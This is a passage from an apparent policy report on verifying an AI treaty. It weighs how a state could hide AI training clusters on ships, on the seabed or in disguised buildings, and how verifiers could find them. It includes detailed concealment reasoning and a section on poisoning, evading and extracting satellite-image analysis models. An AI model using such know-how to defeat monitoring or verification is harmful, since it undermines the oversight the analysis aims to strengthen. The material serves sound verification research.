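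Fuel then becomes the limit. A ship with 100 MW of IT power might use 110 MW in total, because water cooling needs little electricity. Diesel engines burn about 0.2 kilograms of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so they would need about 530 tonnes a day. A supply vessel carrying 5,000 tonnes would have to return every nine or ten days. With 10 MW of IT power, the ship could run for about three months on the same 5,000 tonnes, and would burn about as much fuel each day as an ordinary cargo ship under way. A naval reactor would avoid refuelling but would attract close surveillance.

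Renewable power is less practical for a hidden ship. The trade magazine Offshore reports that the British company Mocean Energy proposes floating units that would draw 0.5 to 1 MW from waves and sunlight and communicate by satellite. Mocean intends them mainly for running trained models. New Atlas' *Floating data center would provide water and electricity to 32,000 homes* describes *Kraaken*, a concept for a 100 MW ship that would draw power from the temperature difference between surface water and deep water. The ship could work only where the surface is warm and the water is deep.

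Training also needs fast links among thousands of chips. A large ship can keep them all in one hull, but containers and capsules spread them out. If each container takes up 90 square metres, fewer than 90 fit within 50 metres of a central point, which is roughly the reach of the optical cables to the nearest switches. Those containers would total about 9 MW. A larger yard would need longer optical links between groups of containers.

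Teague and colleagues estimate that putting 150 to 200 MW on the seabed would require 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. No independently verified capsule has yet reached 2 MW. Teague and colleagues also expect a cluster of 100,000 chips to need hundreds of switches in the lower layer of its network and dozens above. This is probably too low, because a design they cite for 8,192 chips uses 292 switches, and at that ratio 100,000 chips would need more than 3,500. All of these switches would have to work in sealed capsules joined by cables that can withstand seawater.

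Repair is a more serious problem than construction. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 cluster, 100,000 chips would suffer about 47 unexpected interruptions a day. Even if sealed capsules reduced interruptions as much as Natick reduced server failures, about six a day would remain. Operators can often restart the job on spare machines without touching the broken one, but the spares eventually run out. Teague and colleagues also note that a less corrosive atmosphere doesn't prevent failures in optical links. Subsea Cloud claims that it can retrieve a capsule in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has independently demonstrated this for a large cluster.

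A ship can carry technicians and spare parts, which makes it much more practical than the seabed for training. But engines and waves shake the equipment constantly, and salt air corrodes it unless the crew keeps the server rooms sealed. Loose connectors would probably cause more trouble than damaged chips. Sound can also disrupt hard drives. Teague and colleagues cite an experiment in which ordinary underwater speakers, tuned to about 5 kilohertz, disrupted drives so badly that servers dropped out of a shared storage system within minutes. Solid-state drives would avoid this problem because they have no moving parts.

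Seawater makes cooling easier but adds maintenance. New Atlas reports that salt, minerals and marine life can corrode pipes or reduce the flow of heat through them. Microsoft's Orkney capsule was covered in algae and barnacles when it was retrieved. It had still worked, but a training cluster would have to shed far more heat through each square metre of cooling surface.

### Following a ship

International rules require ships of 300 gross tons or more on international voyages, except warships, to carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts the ship's identity, position and course. The vessel planned by Mitsui and Kinetics measures 9,731 gross tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese shipping company partners with Turkish outfit to build a 73MW floating*. Any crew can switch off its transponder or broadcast a false position.

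Synthetic aperture radar can find a ship that has stopped broadcasting AIS signals, because a steel hull stands out against water. Analysts compare radar images with AIS data and investigate ships that appear only on radar. Teague and colleagues note that sanctions enforcement already relies on this technique. Radar can show a ship's length and often its type, but not whether its hold contains computers.

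Port records of fuel deliveries, crew changes, repairs and declared cargo help identify what a ship is carrying and its purpose. A state can falsify records in its own ports, but a foreign shipyard may keep separate records, as may a classification society, which checks a ship's design and condition. The American Bureau of Shipping will probably be the classification society for Samsung's Texas units, according to PortNews' *Samsung Heavy targets world-first 100 MW floating data centre in Texas*. A state that avoided outside yards and inspectors would lose their help with a difficult design.

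A ship's thermal wake depends mostly on whether the ship is moving. A ship travelling at 5 metres a second that mixes 100 MW of waste heat into water 30 metres wide and 10 metres deep warms it by less than 0.02 °C, far below natural variation. If the same ship is anchored in a current of 0.1 metres a second and its plume is 100 metres wide and 5 metres deep, the water warms by about 0.5 °C, which a sensor might detect in calm conditions. The ship's hot funnels would be easier to see in either case, but all working ships have them.

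A data ship looks more suspicious the longer it stays at anchor. Cargo ships earn money by moving, and owners who lay one up usually leave a small crew and run little machinery. A ship that stayed for months with hot funnels, regular fuel deliveries and rotating technicians would need an explanation. It could pose as a floating power plant, which also stays at anchor and runs for years. The verifier could check whether cables carried its electricity ashore and whether the local grid received as much power as the ship's fuel should produce.

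Keeping the ship moving avoids that pattern, and a 10 MW ship would burn no more fuel than many cargo ships. But it would still have to stop somewhere for supplies while carrying little or no cargo. On the high seas, other countries could fly over it and sail close by without permission, which they could not do at a site on land. Boarding it would normally require the consent of the country where it is registered. A moving 10 MW ship is probably the most plausible mobile training site, though no public example shows that it would work.

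### Finding a site on the seabed

Baker and colleagues warn that sites underwater or hidden in other ways would be hard to find if a state kept them highly secret. The warning is persuasive for a finished site. Sunlight fades too quickly in seawater for a satellite to photograph capsules at 35 metres, radar gets almost no echo from them, and a moderate current can dilute their heat. HiCloud told Chinese media that its Hainan modules warmed the surrounding water by less than 1 °C.

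Construction is much easier to detect. Teague and colleagues estimate that only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and that perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables. They also note that only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills to building large pressure-resistant capsules. A verifier could watch those ships and shipyards. But more shipyards could build simpler capsules, and fluid-filled ones don't need to resist the full pressure of the sea.

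A 100 MW site would also need a large power connection and a landing point for its cable. Burying the cable would hide the last stretch but not the substation. Ships would have to return after construction for maintenance. If each of 100 capsules needed lifting once a year, a crane vessel would have to raise about two a week.

Sound might help detect the capsules at closer range. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply (100 to 120 hertz). Teague and colleagues estimate that the capsules' combined noise is 127 to 147 decibels one metre away, on the scale used under water, and that a sensor could detect it down to about 75 decibels. Sound in shallow water fades by roughly 15 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance, which gives a range of about 3 to 60 kilometres. They narrow this to 5 to 20 kilometres because of losses in the seabed. An error of 15 decibels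 would change the range tenfold, so the uncertainty is large.

The US Navy's long-range listening network would be of limited use because it relies on a sound channel in much deeper water. A verifier would probably have to place sensors within the host's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequencies as the capsules. An underwater drone with sonar could show the capsules, but the host might detect it.

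An undersea cluster may be easier to hide in a wind farm, like the one at the Shanghai site, than on empty seabed. More than 50 turbines surround that site, and Teague and colleagues put a single turbine at about 156 decibels, louder than their estimate for an entire 200 MW cluster. A wind farm also gives cables and service vessels an ordinary reason to be there. The verifier's best check might be to estimate the farm's output from wind data and compare it with the electricity that reaches land. A cluster that trained around the clock would also need backup power when the wind dropped.

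Teague and colleagues conclude that a disguised building or an underground site would be an easier way to cheat, mainly because technicians could reach the machines. That seems right at 100,000 H100-equivalents, but a 10 MW site would need only five 2 MW capsules, which one vessel could install in less than half a hectare. By the same acoustic calculation, a sensor would have to come within about 1 to 3 kilometres to detect the site. Even with Natick's improvement in reliability, the operator would still face about four interruptions a week, but could lift all five capsules without keeping a crane vessel there permanently.

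## Evidence from military camouflage and decoys

A state could also build a covert data center on land, in full view of satellites, and disguise it as something else. No published trial seems to have had one team disguise an AI data center and another try to find it. The nearest evidence comes from wars and secret weapons programs, where states have used deception against many of the same sensors.

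A state can try to hide a site so that the verifier never notices it, or disguise it so that the verifier sees the building but mistakes its purpose. It can also build decoys, which are fake sites that use up the verifier's time even if the real site has no disguise.

### A disguised reactor in Syria

One of the best-documented disguises of a large industrial site is the nuclear reactor Syria built at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates. Israel bombed it in September 2007, when the CIA thought it could be close to operating. Syrian engineers had given the building a fake roof and gone to "astonishing lengths" to hide its cooling, ventilation and power lines, according to a think-tank report quoted in *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008). US government experts believed the air intakes were behind louvers along one wall, and that the builders might have planned to push an exhaust stack through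 the fake roof only after the reactor started. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2008), which reported these details, admitted it had been wrong to rely on the absence of a stack.

The cooling system was harder to disguise. In a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), CIA director Michael Hayden said that analysts had marked the building as suspicious in satellite images before a foreign partner identified it as a reactor. In spring 2007, the builders laid large cooling pipes to the river. The analysts checked whether the building could be a conventional power plant or a water treatment works, but neither fitted the evidence.

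Hayden claimed that the pipes would have left little doubt even without the foreign report. Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the blog, distrusts the account because it is an intelligence agency's story of its own success. Nobody can test Hayden's claim, because the CIA did have the report. The case is good evidence that cooling equipment can undermine a disguise, but weaker evidence that images alone would have been enough.

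Outside analysts found the site only after the raid. Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, searched a commercial image of a large part of the region and picked out a tall building about 780 metres from the river, with a pump station on the bank. Knowing that Israel had bombed something in Syria made their search much easier.

Al Kibar resembled a North Korean reactor that produces roughly 25 MW of heat, about as much as a data center with 19 MW of IT power. But a data center of that size could release its heat into the air, so its builder would have to disguise fans and vents instead of river pipes.

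After the raid, Syria cleared the rubble, covered the remains with earth and put up a new building. It told inspectors that the site had been an ordinary military installation without enough electricity or treated water for a reactor, according to SIPRI's *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, got a single visit in June 2008, more than nine months after the raid. After a change of government, inspectors saw newly excavated cooling equipment consistent with a reactor's, which helped settle the matter in August 2026, according to an Associated Press report in Hindustan Times' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*.

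The same report describes a much more successful case of concealment. In July 2026 Syria's new government told the IAEA about another site, where inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in fuel rods. Intelligence agencies may have known about the site, but Syria had never declared it. That much solid uranium would fill only about 4 cubic metres, and it needs no cooling or large power supply. A stockpile of unplugged AI chips would be similarly inconspicuous, though it could not train anything until the state connected it to power and cooling.

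### Tanks and decoys in Kosovo

During NATO's 78-day bombing campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, Serbian forces in Kosovo hid their armoured vehicles and set out fake ones. Near the end of the war, American commanders claimed to have destroyed half of the 300 Serbian tanks there. *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) reports that NATO later cut the figure to 93 tanks hit, 26 of them total losses.

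NATO reached the lower figure by sending 35 experts to Kosovo to examine 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. According to The Independent, they confirmed 26 as destroyed, accepted 67 more as hits based on several sources, and found that 19 were duplicates and nine were decoys. They could not confirm the other 60. Excluding duplicates, decoys accounted for at least 6 percent of the strikes, and for as much as 43 percent if every unconfirmed target was also a decoy.

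Even the corrected count remains disputed. Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report* recounts that Newsweek obtained an Air Force document listing only 14 tanks as verifiably destroyed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* replied that the document was a working draft of one part of the study. The Serbs had also removed damaged vehicles, so an empty strike site could mean a pilot's mistake or a successful hit. Trained investigators on the ground couldn't settle a third of the cases, so a verifier using satellites should expect many suspect buildings that it can neither clear nor confirm.

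Haun flew 28 missions in the campaign, and in 2010 he returned to six of his targets to interview witnesses. Their accounts matched his reports wherever he had seen the target itself. Before one successful attack, radar correctly detected the movement of a reported 50-vehicle convoy but could not show who was in it, and Haun found that they were refugees. A drone then spotted armoured vehicles nearby, and he could see them clearly before firing on them.

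The mission that witnesses did not corroborate involved a metal building about 60 metres long. Haun inferred that it held armour because he had seen heavy tracks leading to it from freshly dug earth banks like those that protected Serbian tanks. This is the closest parallel in his account to a suspected data center, because he had to judge what was inside a building from clues outside it. His mistake shows that several clues can fit a theory without confirming it. However, his sample is very small, and he chose sites near main roads, away from many of the decoys.

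### What a decoy has to imitate

Decoys could fool observers more easily in Kosovo than they could under an AI treaty. Haun flew above 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres) to avoid ground fire and had limited time to look at each target. Drones that flew lower and stayed longer could identify vehicles that other sensors could not. A verifier can watch a suspect building for years, and each new kind of observation adds another feature that a decoy must imitate.

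| Observation | What a decoy data center would have to show | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| One daylight photograph | Cooling equipment and a substation | One satellite pass |
| A series of photographs | Plausible construction, deliveries, parked cars and repairs | Months or years |
| Thermal images at night | Coolers warmer than their surroundings | Every clear pass |
| Electricity measurements | A large, steady load | Day and night |
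| An inspection | Computers and staff with permitted work to do | As long as inspectors stay |

A decoy that could pass every detection test would have to be a working data center. One that passed only the heat and electricity tests would still be expensive to run. A 10 MW decoy would use about 88 million kilowatt-hours a year, and twenty of them would draw 200 MW, more than a real site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws. Decoys that fooled only a camera would be cheaper, but thermal images taken over several nights should expose most of those with visible coolers.

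Instead of building decoys, which an inspector might expose as fake, a state could encourage more of the ordinary buildings that already cause false alarms. These buildings have real customers and electricity bills, and having more of them could make a covert site harder to pick out.

### Why a disguise has to fool several sensors

A disguised data center has to look consistent to every sensor the verifier uses. Suppose a state presents a site with 10 MW of IT power as a cold store, which would also have large coolers that run at night. A cold store of 200,000 cubic metres might use 40 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre a year, or about 0.9 MW on average. The data center would draw about 13 MW in total, so its transformers and coolers would be far too large for a cold store of that size. It would also need nearly as much cooling in winter as in summer, while a cold store needs much less in winter.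 Radar images and photographs might also show too few trucks.

If a disguise has a 90 percent chance of passing a photographic check, 50 percent of passing a thermal check and 40 percent of passing a check of the power supply, it has an 18 percent chance of passing all three, assuming the checks are independent. The real chance could be much higher, because a careful builder would plan for all three together, perhaps by choosing a factory that already needs 13 MW and has its own cooling plant. This is why industrial sites where a data center could share a power connection are the best cover.

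Some disguises may leave analysts unsure for years. Der Spiegel speculated that a guarded site at Qusayr in Syria could hold a reactor or an enrichment plant, while others had called it a missile base or a weapons store. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Is the Facility at Qusayr Syria an Underground Nuclear Facility* judges the site suspicious and probably military, but its analysts lacked information about the power supply. They note that an operator could completely hide a reactor's cooling by drawing water from a well and returning it underground. A 20 MW reactor in Alaska once did this, and it produced more heat than a 10 MW data center would. A verifier could look for wells, pump houses and warm groundwater, but would probably need access to nearby land to measure the groundwater.

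### Deceiving automated image analysis

A violator could also try to mislead the software that searches satellite images. Jingjie He (2025), in *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, describes four threats to such software. Data poisoning corrupts the examples the software learns from. Model evasion alters an object or image so that the trained software misreads it. Data inference reveals what the training examples contained, and model extraction copies the software by studying its answers.

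*The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also addresses these threats. It cites research including physical attacks on software that detects objects from the air and tests of hidden flaws planted in satellite-image classifiers. None of that research appears to involve a data center, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how well a violator could exploit it.

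Keeping the program secret helps the verifier, because a violator would have trouble designing an evasion for a program it had never seen. Limiting who can query the program also helps. Data inference could be especially useful to a violator if the training examples included secret sites, because it might reveal which ones the verifier had already found. He recommends controlling access to data and models, making the programs more robust, training the people who use them, improving monitoring, and planning for failure.

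Human analysts can dismiss the software's false alarms, but a successful evasion produces no alarm, so nobody looks at the image. The verifier could have analysts check a random sample of the buildings that the software cleared. If they checked 10,000 out of a million, they could measure how often the software missed ordinary data centers, but they would have only a 1 percent chance of examining any particular covert site. A better check is to run a second program on different data, such as radar or thermal images, and have analysts examine the places where the two programs disagree.

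Repeated satellite passes also help detection, because a visual trick may not work in every season or from every angle. If a trick had an independent 90 percent chance of fooling the detection program in each image, it would have only about a 12 percent chance of fooling it in all of 20 images. But the images are not fully independent, and a plain roof over the cooling equipment would cover it in every one.

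### Rules against concealment

The United States and the Soviet Union limited concealment in their arms treaties. Their first agreement limiting long-range missiles, reached in 1972 during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means of verification. It also banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, but did not require changes to existing construction practices, according to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*.

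SALT II was more specific. The two governments signed it in 1979, but it never entered into force. The text published by the Federation of American Scientists bans shelters over missile silos if they impede verification. It allows each side to encrypt the data that missiles transmit during tests, except where this would prevent the other from checking compliance. A joint commission would have discussed ambiguous cases, including unintended concealment.

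Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could copy the non-interference commitments of the START treaties, which reduced nuclear arsenals, but they do not work out the details for data centers. A similar rule could ban jamming or blinding satellites, and the parties could extend it to tampering with a verifier's image software or training data.

A concealment rule would be harder to write for data centers than for silos because some owners already cover their equipment for ordinary reasons, and an exemption for existing practices would let them continue. A more useful rule might require any site above a certain power level to leave particular features, such as its cooling equipment, visible from above. SALT II, another possible model, required certain aircraft to have visible differences related to their function so that the other side could tell permitted types from restricted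 ones.

A state that was already hiding a forbidden data center would probably break the rule against concealment too. The rule would still help by persuading honest owners to leave their equipment uncovered. Suppose a country has 1,000 ordinary buildings and five covert data centers, all with covered cooling equipment. A random covered building then has about a 1 in 200 chance of being a covert data center. If the rule led 950 of the ordinary owners to remove their covers, the chance would rise to 1 in 11.

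### Inspecting a suspect building

A rule that let inspectors into undeclared buildings would be much stronger. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that older nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Later agreements made it politically easier to inspect suspect sites, and the strongest systems have had no known major failures. That record is encouraging, but it can't include undiscovered violations. Inspectors also relied on tips from national intelligence agencies to choose where to look.

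The number of inspections matters as much as the right to make them. New START, the most recent treaty in the series, allowed 18 a year. At that rate, inspectors could visit 20 suspect buildings in just over a year, but 300 would take nearly 17 years. Fifty decoys that satellites could not rule out would add almost three more. Wasil and colleagues cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where a state that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection at short notice. A verifier with only a few of these inspections would have to save them for buildings where several kinds of evidence suggested a hidden data center.

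The CIA's *SALT II* defines adequate verification as enough to "protect the substance of SALT", which does not require detecting every small violation. By that standard, inspectors for an AI treaty would concentrate on sites large enough to defeat the treaty's purpose and accept some doubt about smaller ones.

Inspectors would also need to arrive quickly. Uranium particles remained at Al Kibar after months of cleanup, but computers leave no comparable residue. The servers for 10,000 H100s weigh about 160 tonnes, which seven large trucks could carry if weight were the only limit. A verifier could watch the exits by satellite from the moment it requested an inspection, though it would need frequent images and either clear weather or radar. The transformers, pipes and coolers would take longer to remove, so the treaty could require the owner to explain any large power and cooling capacity that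 inspectors found idle.

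## Staff, suppliers, deliveries and network links as sources of evidence

Inspectors can visit only a few buildings a year, and satellite images may give them no reason to choose a well-disguised data center. People and paperwork can provide that reason, because even a hidden one needs builders, suppliers and technicians, and the state hiding it may not control all of them.

### How many people would know

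Companies announce staffing plans for large data centers, usually when they want local support. Meta expected its Hyperion site in Louisiana, with a planned capacity of at least 2,000 MW, to need about 5,000 builders at the peak and 500 permanent staff. That is 2.5 builders and 0.25 staff per megawatt. Microsoft expected about 3,000 builders and 500 staff at Fairwater in Wisconsin, though its first phase needs far less power than Hyperion. At Meta's ratios, a covert site with a facility power of 130 MW would need about 325 builders at the peak and 33 staff. It would probably need more, because even a small site needs a minimum crew.

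Another way to estimate the permanent staff is to count the posts that must be filled day and night. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sickness. Keeping four guards, two electricians, two cooling engineers and four hardware technicians on duty at all times would require about 60 people. A 10 MW site might manage with five posts, or 25 people. The total number of construction workers is higher than the peak number on site, because the crews who pour foundations leave before the electricians arrive. Perhaps a thousand people would have worked on the 130 MW site by the time it opened.

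Few of the workers who build a concealed data center would know its purpose. A concrete worker might believe the building was a warehouse, but an electrician wiring rows of racks would recognise a data center. Baker and colleagues also list as possible sources the officials who order the project, the finance, procurement and legal staff who process it, and the employees of its suppliers. A state could use military construction units and tell each one only about its own task. Fewer people could then explain what the site was for, though nearly as many could still say where it was.

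The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and the FBI checked their backgrounds, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* The American public did not learn of the bomb until August 1945, but Soviet intelligence learned of it much earlier, from sources including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. A 130 MW data center would involve less than a hundredth as many people, so a rival would have far fewer chances to recruit an informant.

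### Researchers who drop out of sight

The researchers are a smaller group than the builders, and outsiders already know many of their names. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. It counts 2,708 people credited on six models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. The rest of the estimate is a rough allowance for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish comparable lists.

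The draft estimates that hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. It cites David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Wider groups are much harder to watch, since about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

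A secret research program can be exposed when its scientists stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing new work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. A lack of publications would be weaker evidence under a treaty that banned frontier AI research, because researchers who complied would stop publishing too. The draft treaty therefore proposes monitoring where former researchers work. The precedent for this monitoring is a center founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

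If a country had 1,000 such researchers and 50 dropped out of contact each year for ordinary reasons, a covert project that took another 100 in one year would triple that year's disappearances. The state could give the missing people nominal posts at a university. The verifier could then check whether they taught classes or published, and whether their colleagues saw them.

A serious weakness of this method is that a covert project may not need famous researchers. The three Chinese models in the draft's count each have fewer than 200 credited contributors, and a team repeating a known training method might need fewer. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, also expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. Those systems would not leave evidence such as job changes or absences from conferences.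 But as Baker and colleagues point out, people would probably still have to build and maintain the data centers, so automation would reduce the evidence left by researchers more than the evidence left by electricians.

The research is even harder to find than the researchers. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than 8 H100s to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips.

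### Orders that don't fit the customer

UN inspectors uncovered part of Iraq's biological weapons program through its purchases. In 1995 they established that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of material for growing bacteria in the late 1980s, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq then admitted producing biological agents for weapons. The inspectors had a strong case because they could compare the purchases with ordinary demand.

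Most data center equipment has many more ordinary buyers. The table gives rough quantities for a site with 100,000 H100s and 130 MW of facility power. The waits are approximate, apply to new orders outside China during the recent shortage, and vary widely between suppliers.

| Equipment | Rough quantity | Makers | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage transformers | 2–4 | Dozens, including Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and China's TBEA | 2–4 years |
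| Switchgear, which connects and protects circuits | Several rooms of cabinets | Many, including ABB, Schneider Electric and Eaton | About a year |
| Chillers | 100–200 | Many, including Carrier, Trane, Daikin and Midea | 6–12 months |
| Large gas turbines, if the site makes its own power | 1–3 | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi dominate | 3–7 years |
| Optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light | Up to 600,000 | A handful of large makers, including InnoLight, Eoptolink and Coherent | Months to a year |

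The transceiver figure assumes one network link per chip and three layers of switches with no loss of capacity between them. Each layer then has 100,000 links, and each link has a transceiver at both ends. Copper cables or a cheaper network design would reduce the number of transceivers.

A factory might order two of these transformers without attracting attention. The order would look much stranger if the same customer also bought chillers for 130 MW of heat but had no known data center and made no product that needed refrigeration. A salesperson might see only one of those orders, so the verifier would need records from several suppliers. Manufacturers' engineers often visit large installations to test the equipment, and they may see enough of the building to recognise what it is. Later orders for spare parts give suppliers more chances to notice.

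The long waits for equipment also help the verifier, because a builder may have to order a transformer or turbine years before the site can open. A state in a hurry could instead take equipment from a declared project, but that would delay the project, and the verifier could ask where the equipment had gone. Some forms of concealment also increase the number of suppliers who could reveal the site. Baker and colleagues note that a state hiding a data center underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centers.

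Procurement evidence would be strongest against a state that imports most of its equipment. China makes its own transformers, switchgear, chillers and transceivers, and its state-owned companies buy them in enormous quantities. Foreign suppliers might therefore see almost no evidence of a covert Chinese site except orders for its chips or for the machines that made them. That part of the supply chain has few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten count three makers of the high-bandwidth memory in frontier AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. However, according to the draft treaty, China's domestic chip industry already produces some notable AI chips.

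### What chip ownership records can establish

Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of chips traced to an owner at 15.7 million out of 20.2 million, which leaves about 4.5 million. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small companies with known names. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

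The "traced" figure is an estimate, and no one has followed individual chips from the factory to a building. Epoch AI (2026) estimates the largest companies' holdings of Nvidia chips from Nvidia's disclosure that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data center revenue. Its researchers divide that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, then check the results against each company's capital spending. This is a sensible way to study the industry, but a 1 percent error in the 15.7 million would be 157,000 chips, more than the covert site in the table contains.

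An untraced chip may be in a hidden data center, or it may belong to a university or a small cloud company, sit in a reseller's warehouse, or have stopped working. A chip with a known owner can also be in a hidden building, because a government could requisition chips from a company whose purchases are public. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 9 percent of the 1.12 million attributed to China. Many of those chips are probably weaker than an H100, so matching the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s would take more of them.

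Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents a separate Epoch dataset, released in September, that estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use. Epoch's researchers warn, in a statement quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it. A verifier who could demand serial numbers and inspect chips could do much better than these estimates, but only for chips that the owners produced for inspection.

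### How long companies have kept projects secret

Companies building data centers often buy land through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. A company called Sharka LLC registered in Texas in January 2018, and in May the city of Midlothian approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for its planned data center. The city didn't reveal that Sharka was Google until July, but residents had known since May that someone was planning a very large data center.

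A utility's request for new power plants can reveal a data center before its owner announces it. In autumn 2024, Entergy asked Louisiana's regulator to approve new gas plants for a large customer. Meta announced the project, Hyperion, several weeks later. Details about how a site operates can stay secret much longer. Google opened a data center in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2006, and in 2021 the city went to court to keep the site's water use records from a newspaper. The city gave up in late 2022, and the records showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water.

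These companies mostly wanted to hide their names from competitors and landowners until a deal was complete, and they still needed public votes, permits and regulators' approval. A state building a covert site could avoid all three and would keep trying to hide the site after it opened. The American cases are therefore a poor guide to how long a state could keep a site secret. But they show that the land purchase and the request for power come early enough to warn a verifier who can see them.

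### Data on a few drives

A verifier shouldn't expect to find a covert training site by looking for trucks full of data or months of heavy internet traffic, because even the huge amount of text needed for training takes up little space. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English it averages about four characters, or 4 bytes. At that size, 30 trillion tokens take up 120 terabytes, which would fit on four 30-terabyte drives or take about 27 hours to send over a 10-gigabit connection. A finished model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns) at 2 bytes each would take up only 2 terabytes. Large collections of video would need more space, but 10 petabytes would still fit on about 330 of the same drives.

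Most of the network traffic in a training run is between the chips, which combine their results at every step. If each of 100,000 chips has a 400-gigabit network port, the ports have a total capacity of 40 million gigabits a second, four million times that of the 10-gigabit connection. Almost all of this traffic stays inside the building, where short cables keep delays and costs down, so someone monitoring the country's internet traffic would not see it.

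Splitting the cluster between two buildings would put some of this traffic on an outside link. For a model with 400 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, each building might have to send 800 gigabytes to the other at every step. With ten-second steps, that is 640 gigabits a second in each direction. A dedicated optical fibre can carry this, but someone has to lay or lease it, and the traffic would continue for months. Encryption would hide the content of the traffic but not its volume or timing.

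Training methods that combine results only once every hundred steps would reduce the average data rate to 6.4 gigabits a second, which is much easier to overlook. The draft treaty would therefore restrict research into such methods.

A site in one building might need no outside network connection. AI Frontiers argues that a secret American AI project would need servers cut off from the outside world to stop rivals stealing its work. This would also deprive a verifier of network evidence. But people who could not log in remotely would have to travel to the site, and their phones or families could reveal it. In 2018 a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava revealed the outlines of military bases, because soldiers had recorded their runs. A state can ban phones from the building more easily than it can control what employees and contractors do outside it.

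Interception is therefore more likely to reveal something about the people and organisations around the data center than about its training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest aiming cyber operations and communications surveillance at AI developers, data centers and chip producers. Scher also suggests financial intelligence, which could detect hiring or chip rentals. Both approaches work best when the verifier already suspects an organisation. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the smallest site that signals intelligence could find, and caution that concealment can suppress the signals.

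### Whistleblowers and spies

Published proposals rely heavily on insiders who might report violations. The draft treaty would give whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and protection from retaliation, and would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation. Scher suggests copying a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government caught hiding a data center might never pay a fine, so the treaty's members would have to fund the rewards.

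Baker and colleagues propose a way for employees under surveillance to report violations. States would regularly send relevant staff to an office secured by the verifier, where each person would have a private conversation of the same length, so nobody watching from outside could tell who had reported a violation. This could work well for declared companies, but a state would leave the staff of a covert site off the list. The verifier might still hear from an accountant or chip engineer at a declared company who had noticed something wrong.

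The more people who know about a hidden data center, the more likely it is that at least one will report it. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of telling the verifier, independently of the others, a group of 1,000 would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one report within three years, compared with 16 percent for a group of 60. If each person's annual chance were 1 in 10,000, those figures would fall to 26 percent and 2 percent. Nobody knows the actual chance in a closed state, and people who live in the same guarded town and fear the same police do not make independent decisions.

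Such a state can also punish families, vet everyone involved and stop them from travelling. Baker and colleagues admit that rewards and protection might not overcome a major effort to divide up the work and ensure loyalty. Interviews have a similar problem. Scher notes that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to interview a facility's staff, but both he and the draft treaty would let a researcher's own government oversee the conversation. This might prevent mistreatment, but it would discourage honest answers. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, many Iraqi scientists refused to speak to UN inspectors without a witness or a tape recorder.

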